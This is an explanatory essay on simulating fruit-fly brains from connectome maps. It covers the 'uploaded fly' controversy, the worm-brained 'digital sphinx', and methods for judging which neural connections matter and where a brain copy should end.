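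To see what the connectome contributed, one has to look at the rules that joined it to the body. The body model supplied the stepping. A hand-written rule made the fly turn by shrinking the steps on the side where the odour was stronger, multiplying them by

$$1 - 0.8\,e\,v \qquad \text{(but never by less than 0.3)}$$

The number $e$, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the odour differs between left and right. The network supplied only $v$, the activity of the mushroom body's output neurons that promote approach minus that of the neurons that promote avoidance. In the intact network $v$ averaged 1.41, so a clear difference in odour shrank the steps to 0.3 of their size and the fly turned sharply. In the shuffled network $v$ was 0.11, so the same difference shrank the steps only to 0.91 of their size and the fly hardly turned.

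The researchers also deleted the mushroom body and set $v$ to 1.44 by hand. All 20 of these flies reached all three sources in a test arena. A single constant could therefore replace the mushroom body's more than 4,600 neurons for finding food in this setting. The researchers acknowledge that their study does not show that the connectome computes the turn.

The activity inside the network was also wrong. Any odour activated 68 percent of the simulated Kenyon cells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a living fly, and two different odours produced almost the same pattern. The cells kept firing after the odour had gone. The simulated flies still navigated almost perfectly, because the task only required $v$ to be large and positive.

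Learning went wrong in a similar way. When the researchers paired an odour with a signal standing for punishment, synapses in the mushroom body weakened, and afterwards none of 20 simulated flies reached the odour's source. But flies that received the punishment signal without the odour avoided it just as much, because their Kenyon cells were firing anyway. Without this second group, the first result would have looked like normal learning. Reducing the output of one class of neuron to 15 percent of its original strength brought the odour response close to a real fly's. After that, only flies that had experienced the odour and the punishment signal together avoided the odour.

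### The "uploaded" fly

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that employs Philip Shiu as head of engineering, had released a video of a similar fly in March 2026. The fly walks across sand towards food, stops to groom, then eats, while a picture of its brain flickers beside it. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg, 2026). But he added that it could not form long-term memories and that the scan had not included its body.

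The announcement does not explain the 91 percent, but the figure matches the score of Shiu's original model on the 164 predictions. Those predictions were about how particular neurons affect other neurons or the proboscis, in a simulated brain with no body. The score does not measure how well a simulated fly walks, grooms or finds food.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the fly worked. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed signals from the simulated senses to Shiu's brain model and read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body. DNa01 and DNa02 set the direction, oDN1 set the speed, and others started grooming or feeding. Controllers that earlier researchers had trained to imitate real flies then moved the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body. The post calls the activity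 in the visual system "decorative", because it had little influence on behaviour, and warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone is enough.

Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a fly's nerve cord has about 15,000 neurons to turn commands into leg movements, and that Eon's fly had none of them. It argues that three rules could replace the connectome and produce much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body trained to balance and walk can turn even badly timed signals into a convincing step. Kenneth Hayworth, who advised Eon privately, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

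Shiu largely accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter, for its article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. That is reasonable, but by that standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and Eon had added a body that could walk without the model.

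### The digital sphinx

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington responded within weeks with *The digital sphinx* (2026), in which they connected a simulated fly body to a simulation of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. They based the connection weights on synapse counts and the signs on neurotransmitters. The fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons.

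They built the sphinx in three steps:

1. They sent signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, mixing them at random. A signal about the angle of a leg could end up in a neuron for smell.
2. They ran the worm's network on these signals and left its weights unchanged.
3. They passed the activity of the worm's motor neurons to a decoder, an artificial neural network that controlled 42 motors in the fly's legs. They trained the decoder by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewarded it for matching the leg movements of real flies.

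The sphinx walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. All the learning took place in the decoder. The skill can't have come from the worm's wiring, because worms have no legs and move by wriggling.

It is easy to see how a decoder can do this for a rhythmic movement. Suppose that two neurons rise and fall once per step, one following $\sin \omega t$ and the other $\cos \omega t$. A joint that should swing by 20 degrees, a twelfth of a cycle ahead of the first neuron, has to follow

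$$20\sin(\omega t + 30^\circ) = 17.3\sin\omega t + 10\cos\omega t$$

The decoder only has to find two numbers, 17.3 and 10. Two other numbers could make another joint swing by any amount at any point in the cycle. The two neurons supply a rhythm, and it doesn't matter which animal they come from. In the sphinx, even the rhythm came partly from the body, because each step sent a new wave of signals through the worm's neurons.

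Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, but they did not test this, as the reviewers pointed out in comments published with the paper. One reviewer noted that the worm's circuits produce rhythms of their own, which the decoder may have used, and another suspected that navigation would be harder to fake than walking. These are fair objections to the claim that the worm's wiring contributed nothing, but they don't affect the main result, that a body can move realistically with a simulated brain from the wrong species.

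The sphinx does not replicate Eon's method exactly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon describes hand-chosen links to controllers trained beforehand. In both cases, the ability to walk came from outside the connectome. Srinivas Turaga, who works on connectome models at the Janelia Research Campus, told the magazine that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were attached to the body the way Eon did it.

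### Connectomes that play video games

In September 2026, programmers began using the newly released map of the male fly to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* describes two of these projects. Alex Wormuth used each frame of the shooting game *Doom* to stimulate sensory neurons and converted the resulting activity into key presses. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons as reinforcement. Jessica Paquette did something similar with *Super Mario 64*, and her video shows Mario jumping and repeatedly running into walls.

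Another video appeared to show a fly playing *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Mineault (2026) examined such demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that this one's creator had trained the system so heavily on a single song that it had in effect memorised a sequence of moves. It made little use of what was on the screen and could not play other songs.

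Other projects put a flexible trained network, like the sphinx's decoder, on top of the connectome, or passed the training signal back through the connectome. Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist who enjoyed the demonstrations, writes that in such cases the connectome is "beside the point". He concluded that most of the projects whose code he could find did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement.

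Flies don't play *Doom*, so there is also no real fly behavior to compare with a simulated fly brain's play. Its score, high or low, cannot show whether it works like a real brain.

### Better evidence than behaviour

A behaviour is better evidence that a copy is right when a wrong copy would be less likely to produce it. A trained decoder can produce fly-like walking from a worm's brain, so realistic walking with such a decoder is almost no evidence about the brain. Reaching an odour source in the untrained simulation is slightly stronger evidence, because the shuffled network usually failed. (Whether shuffling is a fair comparison is a separate question.) But the simulation reached the source as well with a constant value of $v$ as with the real wiring.

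A match between model and animal is better evidence if nobody fitted the model to that behaviour. Shiu's model was fitted to MN9's response to sugar, so that response is a poor test of it. Grooming is a good test because it wasn't used in the fitting. Leaving the connectome's weights unchanged, as Brunton and colleagues did, isn't enough if a component attached to the connectome was trained to produce the behaviour. Hand-written rules need the same scrutiny, since a programmer can build in the right behaviour without any training.

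A model is less likely to match the animal by accident when it has to predict the activity of neurons that weren't used to build it. Only recordings from flies, for instance, could show which of Lappalainen's models were right about the direction T4c neurons prefer. Recordings also showed that the Kenyon cells were overactive in a simulation that navigated well. The Carboncopies Foundation therefore wants to judge emulations by whether their neurons fire in the same patterns as the animal's, including when the animal is doing nothing in particular.

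Researchers can also damage the model and the animal in the same way and compare the results. This can reveal differences between circuits that behave identically when intact, such as the circuit in which neuron C fires only if A and B are both active and the five-neuron version that does the same by inhibition. Silencing one of the inhibitory neurons in the five-neuron version lets C fire when only A or only B is active, while silencing a neuron in the original never makes C fire more easily. This is why the five correct predictions about silencing neurons in thirsty flies are stronger evidence for the model than a video of a fly drinking.

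A correct prediction about damage can tell us little if the modeller has built in the result. Deleting the mushroom body from the untrained simulation stopped the flies from approaching odours, as one would expect in a real fly. But the turning rule took $v$ from the mushroom body's output neurons, so without them $v$ was zero and the simulated fly could not turn towards anything. These flies still walked and avoided walls, which was more informative.

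All of these tests compare a model with flies in general. The fly that supplied the FlyWire map was dead before anyone could simulate it, so Shiu and colleagues tested their predictions on other flies. Their success shows that the map captures much of what flies have in common, such as extending the proboscis for sugar. To test whether a simulation copies a particular fly, researchers would have to train that fly, for example to avoid a smell that most flies like, then map its brain and see whether the simulation avoids the smell too.

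## Which connections matter

If a fly has learned to avoid a smell, most of the millions of connections in its brain probably have nothing to do with that memory, and a copy might be able to leave many of them out. Researchers have several tests for whether a connection matters, but different tests can give opposite results for the same connection.

A hypothetical fly circuit has five neurons. A and B detect an approaching shadow and always fire together, and each makes 30 synapses on C. C makes only 4 synapses on M, the motor neuron that makes the fly jump. D detects a touch on the wing and makes 12 synapses on M. Each synapse from an active neuron adds one unit of input. C fires when its input reaches 20. M is much smaller and fires when its input reaches 3.

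| Connection | Synapses | Stimulating the sender fires the receiver | Removal stops the jump from a shadow | Removal stops the jump from a touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 30 | Yes | No | No |
| B to C | 30 | Yes | No | No |
| C to M | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| D to M | 12 | Yes | No | Yes |

The connection from C to M ranks as the least important by synapse count, but the shadow can trigger the jump only through it. The connection from A to C has 30 synapses, and stimulating A makes C fire. Yet the fly would behave the same without this connection, because the input from B is enough to make C fire.

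Real flies have a link much like the one from C to M. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* reports that the giant fibre makes only 13 chemical synapses on the jump motor neuron, counting both sides of the body. Those synapses supply half a percent of the motor neuron's input, whereas a pathway in the simulation generally had to supply about 2 percent to make its target fire. The fly can still jump because of the gap junctions that the map lacks.

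### Connections that are not really there

Some connections in a map do not exist in the animal. Software may mark a synapse where there is none, or assign a real one to the wrong neuron. The FlyWire team proofread the shapes of neurons but not the individual synapses. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes how researchers filter the result:

1. They discard a synapse if the software could not assign both of its sides to a traced piece of a cell.
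2. They discard a synapse if the software gave it a low confidence score.
3. For most analyses, they ignore any connection with fewer than five synapses.

The third step works because several independent mistakes are unlikely to fall on the same pair of neurons. But the preprint of *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* calls the threshold of five synapses "reasonable but arbitrary", since there is no natural gap in the synapse counts. Researchers have used a threshold of two in the optic lobes. Seung points out that most cell types there have many cells, which provide many examples of each kind of connection to compare. Most types in the central brain have only one neuron on each side.

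Missed synapses are a bigger problem than false ones. The published version of *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* puts the total in the fly's brain at around 130 million, of which 54.5 million, or 42 percent, join two proofread neurons. Most of the rest lie on thin twigs that nobody has attached to a neuron. If every synapse had an independent 42 percent chance of being in the map, a connection with ten synapses would almost certainly appear, but it would have only a 42 percent chance of reaching the threshold of five. (Real losses are less even, because synapses on the same twig go missing together.)

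More careful tracing reduces the problem. *Quantitative neuroanatomy for connectomics in Drosophila* reports a method that found 88 percent of twigs and estimates that the method recovers more than 99 percent of connections with at least three synapses.

### Connections that recur in other flies

Another way to screen out errors is to keep only the connections that also appear in other brains. Strong connections recur much more often than weak ones. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* reports that a connection supplying at least 0.9 percent of a cell type's input has a better than 90 percent chance of recurring. Only about 7 percent of connections are this strong, but they contain 54 percent of all synapses. The chance of recurring reaches 99 percent at a 2.6 percent share of input, or at 31 synapses.

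The rule has exceptions, such as the 34-synapse connection onto DNp42 that exists on only one side of one fly. Leaving out such a connection does little harm in research on flies in general. It does much more harm when copying that particular fly, because the connections that don't recur are part of what makes it different from other flies.

### Measuring the effect of one neuron on another

A more direct test is to activate a neuron and see how others respond. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose doing this throughout the fly's brain. The effectome would be a table like $W$ whose entries give the direct effect of a small change in one neuron's activity on another neuron.

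It isn't enough to watch the two neurons. If X and Y both receive input from a third neuron, Z, they will rise and fall together even if X has no effect on Y. Pospisil and colleagues therefore want experimenters to make X sensitive to light and drive it with a randomly flickering laser, L. The flicker has nothing to do with Z, so any relation between L and Y must come from X. In the simplest case, the effect of X on Y is

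$$\beta = \frac{\text{Cov}(L, Y)}{\text{Cov}(L, X)}$$

where Cov, the covariance, measures how much two signals vary together. If X has no effect on Y, the top of the fraction approaches zero as the recording gets longer, whatever Z does.

With 140,000 neurons, there are about 20 billion pairs to measure. Only about 0.01 percent of the pairs share a synapse, so measuring only those would leave some two million. Zanichelli and colleagues note that this reduction depends on assuming that neurons without a synapse between them have no substantial direct effect on each other. The peptide signals in the worm show that this assumption can fail. Pospisil and colleagues allow for this by using the connectome only as a starting guess, which can be corrected with enough data. But they measure effects after one millisecond in their simulations, so this version of the method would miss slow signals.

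In a simulation of 121,327 neurons, the starting guess reduced the amount of data needed at least tenfold. The simulation was favourable to the guess because the true effects in it were also based on synapse counts, although the researchers altered them to imitate differences between flies. The 2024 paper does not report an effectome measured in real flies.

Pospisil and colleagues also used the map to suggest where experimenters should start. They looked for patterns of activity that would persist longest if each neuron simply added up its inputs. Each of the ten strongest patterns involved about 50 neurons on average, few enough for researchers to stimulate and record.

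Even a complete effectome would describe the brain in only one state. In the five-neuron circuit, stimulating A makes C fire if B is silent, but changes nothing if B is already making C fire. Pospisil and colleagues acknowledge that the effects they want to measure depend on what the rest of the brain is doing.

### Removing connections

A connection matters if removing it stops the animal from doing something. It may still matter if removing it has no effect, because other connections may be doing the same job.

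*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* describes a simulated fly whose Kenyon cells were far too active, partly because of eleven types of excitatory neuron in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell. The researchers silenced these types separately and together.

| Types silenced | Kenyon cells active | Expected from adding the separate effects |
|---|---|---|
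| None | 68% | – |
| The most influential type | 50% | – |
| Any one of the other ten | 66–68% | – |
| The three largest | 25% | 46% |
| All eleven | 3% | 40% |

Someone who silenced only one type at a time would conclude that ten of the eleven hardly matter.

A removal experiment shows whether a network needs a connection when everything else stays the same. Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, ask whether *any* network could produce the same responses without it. In their simplest example, a neuron receives two inputs and responds with

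$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$$

Suppose the response is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is −1. The first observation means that $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, and the second that $w_1 - w_2 \le 0$. So $w_2$ must be at least 0.5, which means the second connection exists and is excitatory. The first weight could be positive, negative or zero.

Which connections are necessary depends on which responses are on the list. If the neuron must also respond with 0.3 when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, then $w_1$ has to be 0.3, and both connections are necessary.

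### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Researchers can also change synaptic strengths slightly and see how much the whole network's activity changes. In many models, a few combinations of parameters have a large effect and most have very little. Modellers call the sensitive combinations stiff and the others sloppy.

The two-neuron loop has one of each. When both weights are 0.99 and $\tau$ is 10 milliseconds, activity fades with a time constant of one second.

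| Change to the weights | Time constant |
|---|---|
| None | 1 second |
| Raise both by 1% | 100 seconds |
| Lower both by 1% | 0.5 seconds |
| Raise one by 1% and lower the other by 1% | 0.995 seconds |

The circuit's behavior is sensitive to the product of the two connection weights (the product is "stiff") but barely changes when their ratio changes and the product stays fixed (the ratio is "sloppy"), so it makes no sense to ask which connection matters more.

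Models of the fly's compass have a similar weakness. The compass is a ring of neurons with a single bump of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns and stays put when the fly is still, even in the dark. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) trained model compasses on several maps of this circuit. These worked almost perfectly, but they broke when all the weights changed by 1 percent. They also failed on a different map, except when the two maps differed only in how strictly their makers had filtered the connections, where refitting about 30 numbers repaired them.

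Real synapses fluctuate by far more than 1 percent, and recordings show that a fly's compass gets worse only gradually in darkness. The extreme sensitivity is therefore probably a property of the trained models, not of the fly. A modeller who used such a network to decide which synapse strengths to measure precisely could choose the wrong ones.

### Rewired controls

Researchers test whether the overall pattern of connections matters by comparing the real wiring with rewired controls, in which the connections are shuffled. The conclusions they can draw depend on which features of the wiring the shuffling preserves.

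A common method swaps the receivers of two connections. If neuron 1 connects to neuron 2, and neuron 3 to neuron 4, the swap connects neuron 1 to neuron 4 and neuron 3 to neuron 2. After many such swaps, most neurons have new partners, but every neuron still has as many incoming and outgoing connections as before.

| Control | What it keeps | What a difference from the real network shows |
|---|---|---|
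| Random network | The numbers of neurons and connections | The real wiring is not random |
| Shuffled weights | The wiring and the overall set of weights | It matters which connections are strong |
| Swapped partners | Each neuron's numbers of incoming and outgoing connections | It matters who connects to whom |
| Swaps within cell classes | Also the number of connections between each pair of classes | It matters which cells within a class connect |
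| Swaps between neighbours | Each neuron's numbers, and roughly where its partners are | The effect isn't only a matter of distance |
| Targeted shuffle | Everything except one set of connections | That set matters |

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network with the fly's wiring to move a simulated fly, and trained control networks in the same way. In the sharpest turns, the body's direction was off by 8 degrees with the real wiring, 14 degrees when neurons swapped partners but kept their number of connections, and 125 degrees with a random network. Most of the real wiring's advantage over the random network therefore comes from the number of connections each neuron has, so using only that control would exaggerate how much the exact partners matter.

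The lower error isn't evidence that the trained network works like a fly's brain, either. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory. In Shiu's model, the same change stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding.

### What exact wiring does in a larva's brain

*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (Therianos, 2026) used a series of controls to separate what depends on exact wiring from what doesn't. The study simulated 2,825 neurons from a fly larva's brain, taking the connection weights from the wiring map and fitting nothing to recordings. It compared this network with 1,000 versions that swapped which neurons were connected but preserved how many connections each neuron had, its total outgoing weight and the overall set of weights.

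The network's overall response hardly depended on the exact wiring. One measure, which compares the largest amplification in a single step with the long-run rate of growth or decay, was 1.33 for the real wiring, 1.31 for the swapped versions and 2.08 for a random network. The real and swapped values agree partly because swapping kept the outgoing weights, which also fixes a quantity related to amplification. Swapping also barely changed the number of independent patterns of activity the network could carry, provided the input was rich enough.

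Signals took a very different path. Therianos fed noise into the network through a small set of input neurons and counted how many neurons became active.

| Network | Neurons active |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 20% |
| Swaps within cell classes | 39% |
| Swapped partners | 67% |
| Random network | 100% |

With the real wiring, activity stayed mostly in the smell pathway. The difference was greatest for the Kenyon cells, of which 6.5 percent were active with the real wiring and 95 percent after swaps within cell classes. So a copy could have the right number of connections between every pair of cell classes and still send signals to the wrong neurons.

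The swapped networks didn't keep each neuron's total incoming weight. When Therianos restored it, about 37 percent of the confinement came back, but the active neurons were mostly different. The simulation leaves out many features of real neurons, so the percentages don't apply to a living larva.

Therianos also withdrew two claims after stricter tests. One was that the exact wiring of the mushroom body's input zone helps spread odour signals over more dimensions. In its best run, the real network had scored 1.54, higher than all 30 controls. But its average over three runs was 1.42, well within the controls' range of 1.20 to 1.52.

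### Tuning a model on the real wiring

A rewired control can also be unfair because of values missing from the map, such as how easily each type of cell fires. Modellers often adjust these values until the network with the real wiring works, then use the same values for the shuffled network.

Suppose two wirings are equally good on average, but each works best with different settings:

| Setting | Score of real wiring | Score of shuffled wiring |
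|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The real and shuffled wirings both average 0.7 across all settings. If a modeller keeps only the settings in which the real wiring scores at least 0.8, settings 1 and 3 remain. In those two, the real wiring averages 0.85 and the shuffled wiring 0.55, so the selection alone produces an advantage of 0.3.

Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, calculates the size of this bias. If the wirings are equally good and their scores follow a bell curve, the false advantage is

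$$\sigma(1-\rho)\lambda$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores across settings, and $\lambda$ increases as the modeller keeps a smaller share of the settings. With a spread of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, keeping the best half of the settings creates a false advantage of 0.04, and keeping the best tenth creates one of 0.09.

Liu compares three protocols:

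- **Shared tuning** selects settings that make the real wiring work and uses them for both wirings.
- **Separate tuning** finds the best settings for each wiring and compares the best scores.
- **Data-limited tuning** does the same, but allows only settings that agree with independent measurements.

To check for bias, Liu also compared pairs of shuffled networks and labelled one of each pair "real". Shared tuning gave the labelled network an average advantage in every set of comparisons, about 0.016 in the mushroom body and as much as 0.18 in the compass.

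### Claims that survive and one that reverses

Liu's model of the mushroom body learned to associate 60 odours, one after another, with reward or punishment, and was scored on how well it remembered them at the end. The compass model had to keep its bump at the right angle in the dark. The table shows the advantage of the real wiring over a shuffled version.

| Feature of the real wiring | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Data-limited tuning |
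|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Whole compass circuit | +0.72 | +0.61 | No suitable data |
| Outputs of the Kenyon cells | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The dopamine pathways passed every test. The compass passed both tests that Liu could apply, and no fully rewired compass held a bump in any of 400 settings. But Liu varied only six numbers for the whole circuit, and notes that Yad and Nabila found that a shuffled compass can hold a heading, though not on a ring, if training adjusts every neuron separately.

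Kenyon cells come in three subtypes, and the controls in the last row shuffled their outputs across subtypes. The real wiring's advantage over these controls depends on an unmeasured number, the share of active cells that belong to the smallest subtype, α′β′. This subtype makes up 17.7 percent of all Kenyon cells. The real wiring did better when fewer than about 15 percent of the active cells were α′β′, and the shuffled wiring did better when more than about 22 percent were. Selecting settings in which the model learned well favoured low shares, and therefore the real wiring.

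Experiments suggest that α′β′ cells are the most excitable subtype, so their share of the active cells should be above 17.7 percent. When Liu allowed only such settings, the advantage reversed. More recent imaging found that an odour activates about 30 percent of α′β′ cells, 10 percent of the αβ subtype and 7 percent of the γ subtype. Given the number of cells of each subtype, α′β′ cells then make up

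$$\frac{0.30 \times 917}{0.30 \times 917 + 0.10 \times 1{,}771 + 0.07 \times 2{,}489} \approx 44\%$$

of the active cells. With shares around this value, the real wiring learned adequately in only 1 of 120 settings, while the shuffled wiring did so in about a third of them.

Real flies learn odours with this wiring, so the result can't mean that the wiring is bad for learning. The model must be missing something, or the imaging conditions may not match the learning task. In either case, the +0.09 and the −0.09 are weak evidence about the fly.

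Liu also tested Lappalainen and colleagues' trained models of the fly's visual system with the real wiring rotated by 180 degrees. The rotated wiring should be almost as good as the real one because it does the same computation on a rotated image, and a decoder that allows for the rotation can bring its error close to the original's.

| Wiring | Typical error with shared tuning |
|---|---|
| Real | 5.25 |
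| Inputs shuffled in space | 5.74 |
| Rotated | 7.01 |
| Always predicting no motion | 5.77 |

With shared tuning, the rotated wiring did worse in all 50 models than both a shuffle that destroys the shape of each cell's inputs and no network at all. The decoder had learned to read the original network, so it read the rotated one backwards. After 20,000 more training steps, the rotated wiring still ranked below the shuffled wiring.

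The same problem affects the comparison in which simulated flies found far more odour sources with the real wiring than with shuffled connections. Both networks used the settings from Shiu's model, which were chosen partly by tuning a network with real wiring. The flies with shuffled connections might have found many more sources if the settings had been tuned for their network.

### Copying everything

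Whether a connection matters depends on the function. In the five-neuron circuit, the connection from C to M is essential for escaping a shadow and useless for escaping a touch. A simulated fly that only has to escape shadows can leave out D, but a copy of everything the fly does has to keep any connection that matters for anything the fly might do, including things no experimenter has thought to test.

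Testing connections one at a time doesn't show which ones can safely be left out together. The connection from A to C tests as redundant, and so does the one from B to C, but a copy without both would never jump at a shadow. A copy that kept only B's connection would still jump but, unlike the original, would have no backup if B died.

A copy that must reproduce more functions also has less freedom in its connection strengths. In the two-neuron loop, for example, the sloppy ratio of the weights starts to matter if other circuits respond to the difference between the two neurons' firing rates.

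The five-synapse threshold is therefore a poor rule for copying an individual fly, though it is sensible for studying flies in general. It would be better to keep the weak connections and record how likely each one is to be real. That would still leave out the connections the map has missed, which take a lot of work to find. In FlyWire, 44.7 percent of the receiving sides of synapses belong to a proofread neuron, and raising that to 50 percent would mean proofreading more than 700,000 more fragments.

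## Where a copy begins and ends

Someone who copies every connection in a piece of brain still has to decide where the piece ends. Wherever they put the edge, axons cross it, and the copy needs something to replace the signals those axons carried.

### A block of cortex

The detailed maps of mammalian cortex cover about a cubic millimetre each, and most of the input to a block of that size probably comes from outside it. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* relies on a 2009 estimate by Armen Stepanyants and colleagues that 76 percent of the synapses in a region 800 micrometres across come from neurons beyond its edge. A neuron in this part of the cat's brain receives about 5,800 synapses, so roughly 4,400 of them would come from outside the region. An electron microscope shows these synapses as clearly as the others, but their axons extend beyond the imaged block,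 so the map can't show which cells they came from.

Using a bigger block reduces the share of connections that come from outside it, but only slowly. The cat model assumes that as many as half the synapses in layers 2/3 and 4 come from outside the primary visual cortex. Modellers also can't fill in the missing connections by extending the pattern they see inside the block. *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture* reproduces many features of local wiring with a model based on how close neurons are, but most of the brain's connections are long-range, and the model needs a second set of positions for every neuron to describe them.

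Other estimates of local input vary widely. Nicoll and Blakemore, in *Patterns of Local Connectivity in the Neocortex*, calculated the share of input that is local in rat visual cortex from how often neighbouring cells connect. *Layer 1 of somatosensory cortex* counted the cells that send input to two types of layer 5 neuron in a part of the mouse cortex that handles touch.

| Source | Receiving neurons | Share of input from nearby |
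|---|---|---|
| Stepanyants and colleagues | Cat visual cortex | 24% of synapses |
| Nicoll and Blakemore | Rat visual cortex, layer 2/3 | About 70% of excitatory synapses |
| Nicoll and Blakemore | Rat visual cortex, layer 5 | Less than 1% of excitatory synapses |
| *Layer 1 of somatosensory cortex* | Mouse touch cortex, layer 5 | 63% or 80% of cells, depending on the type |

These figures measure different things. The mouse study counted cells, and a nearby cell may make more or fewer synapses than a distant one. Nicoll and Blakemore included only synapses from neighbouring pyramidal neurons, and each study defined "nearby" differently. The true share for a given block is therefore uncertain, but in every estimate some of a neuron's input comes from farther away.

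Modellers have to invent the missing input to run a copied block. *Multi-scale account of the network structure of macaque visual cortex* models each visual area as a one-square-millimetre patch and connects the patches, but about 32 percent of each neuron's input still comes from outside the simulated network. The modellers calculated this by subtracting the synapses they could account for from the total. They then gave every neuron in an area the same number of outside synapses.

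Getting the amount of outside input right is hard. Schuecker and colleagues found that a few percent more of it to some layers made their model of the same areas jump to impossible firing rates. The timing of the input also matters, as the earlier example of neuron C, which fires only when A and B fire together, shows. If A and B each fire in the same 10 percent of moments, so does C. But if B lies outside the block and a modeller replaces it with random spikes at the same average rate, A and B will coincide in only 1 percent of moments, so C will fire a tenth as often.

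A recording of B would restore the timing as long as the block had no effect on B. But cortical areas send signals in both directions, so the block's output affects its later input. Once the copy did anything the original hadn't done, the recording would no longer match the input B would have sent.

### The brain and the nerve cord

It seems safer to put the edge of a copy where few axons cross, such as at a fly's neck. Of the roughly 156,000 neurons in the female map, about 1,300 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and about 1,800 ascending neurons carry signals back.

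*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* shows what a cut there would separate. The researchers calculated how strongly each neuron could influence every other one, across about 24 billion pairs. They modeled a steady signal entering one neuron and added up its effects along all routes through the network. They weighted each connection by its share of the receiving neuron's synapses.

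Researchers found that the strongest influence on each of the fly's effectors, the neurons that drive muscles, glands and internal organs, usually came from sensors in the same body part. In the pharynx, for instance, motor neurons move the throat, which stimulates sensors there that in turn influence the motor neurons. Weaker links connect such loops over longer distances. For example, sensors in the crop, where the fly stores food, also influence the throat, perhaps to stop the fly eating when the crop is full.

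The brain contains the motor neurons for the eyes, antennae and mouthparts, so a copy of the brain alone would keep the neural part of the loops that control them. It would lose the motor neurons for the legs, wings and abdomen. Some loops pass through the neck twice. The descending neuron DNp10 triggers landing when a surface approaches, and according to the map it can make the legs extend. An ascending neuron, AN06B002, receives signals from the legs and can inhibit DNp10, presumably once the feet touch down. A copy of the brain alone would still have DNp10 but would not receive the signal from the legs that inhibits it.

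How much the nerve cord matters depends on what the copy is for. The mushroom body, which stores memories of smells, and the central complex, which handles navigation, have little influence on effectors such as muscles. The *Nature* team describes them as supervising actions that other circuits carry out. A copy meant only to preserve a fly's memory of a smell could perhaps omit the nerve cord, but the memory would then be hard to test through behaviour.

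The influence scores are a rough guide. They treat excitation and inhibition alike, so two routes that cancel each other in the animal add up in the score. The team warns that the scores are no substitute for experiments. The map also contains only part of each loop, because the rest runs through a muscle, a moving body part and a sense organ.

### The body

*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) ran both maps of a complete fly nervous system, one female and one male, with the neuron equations from Shiu's model, and connected them to simulated bodies for walking and flying. It fed sensory signals from the bodies to the matching sensory neurons and converted motor neuron spikes into forces at the joints. Where a behaviour failed to appear, Muñoz Arias added an engineered controller and labelled it as a stand-in.

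| Behaviour | Result without a stand-in | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the proboscis to sugar | Worked in all five runs with each map | None |
| Resisting a push on a leg joint | Worked, more strongly with the male map | None |
| Standing and walking | The body sagged and tipped over | A walking controller that takes commands from a few descending neurons |
| Staying upright in flight | The fly tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second | A trained flight controller |

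Muñoz Arias then swapped the devices that move the legs, using 20 settings for each map. The devices ranged from a simple source of force to a pair of artificial muscles that can only pull and an electric motor with gears. Muñoz Arias measured the leg reflex by dividing how far a push moved the joint with the devices switched on by how far it moved with them off. The reflex counted as surviving if this ratio was below 0.9 and at least half of the joints and directions tested showed less movement with the devices on.

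The reflex survived in 39 of the 40 settings. The one failure, at 0.92, came when one joint of every leg had motors and the rest had artificial muscles. The reflex worked when all the joints had motors, so the likely cause was the mismatch between neighbouring joints. In a separate series of tests with a springy device, heavy enough damping eliminated the reflex in both flies.

Control networks show that the reflex depends on the wiring. With the male map, the ratio for one push was between 0.29 and 0.51 across the four devices. It was between 0.60 and 1.01 in networks that kept the cell types but shuffled the partners within each type, or kept the partners but shuffled the synapse counts.

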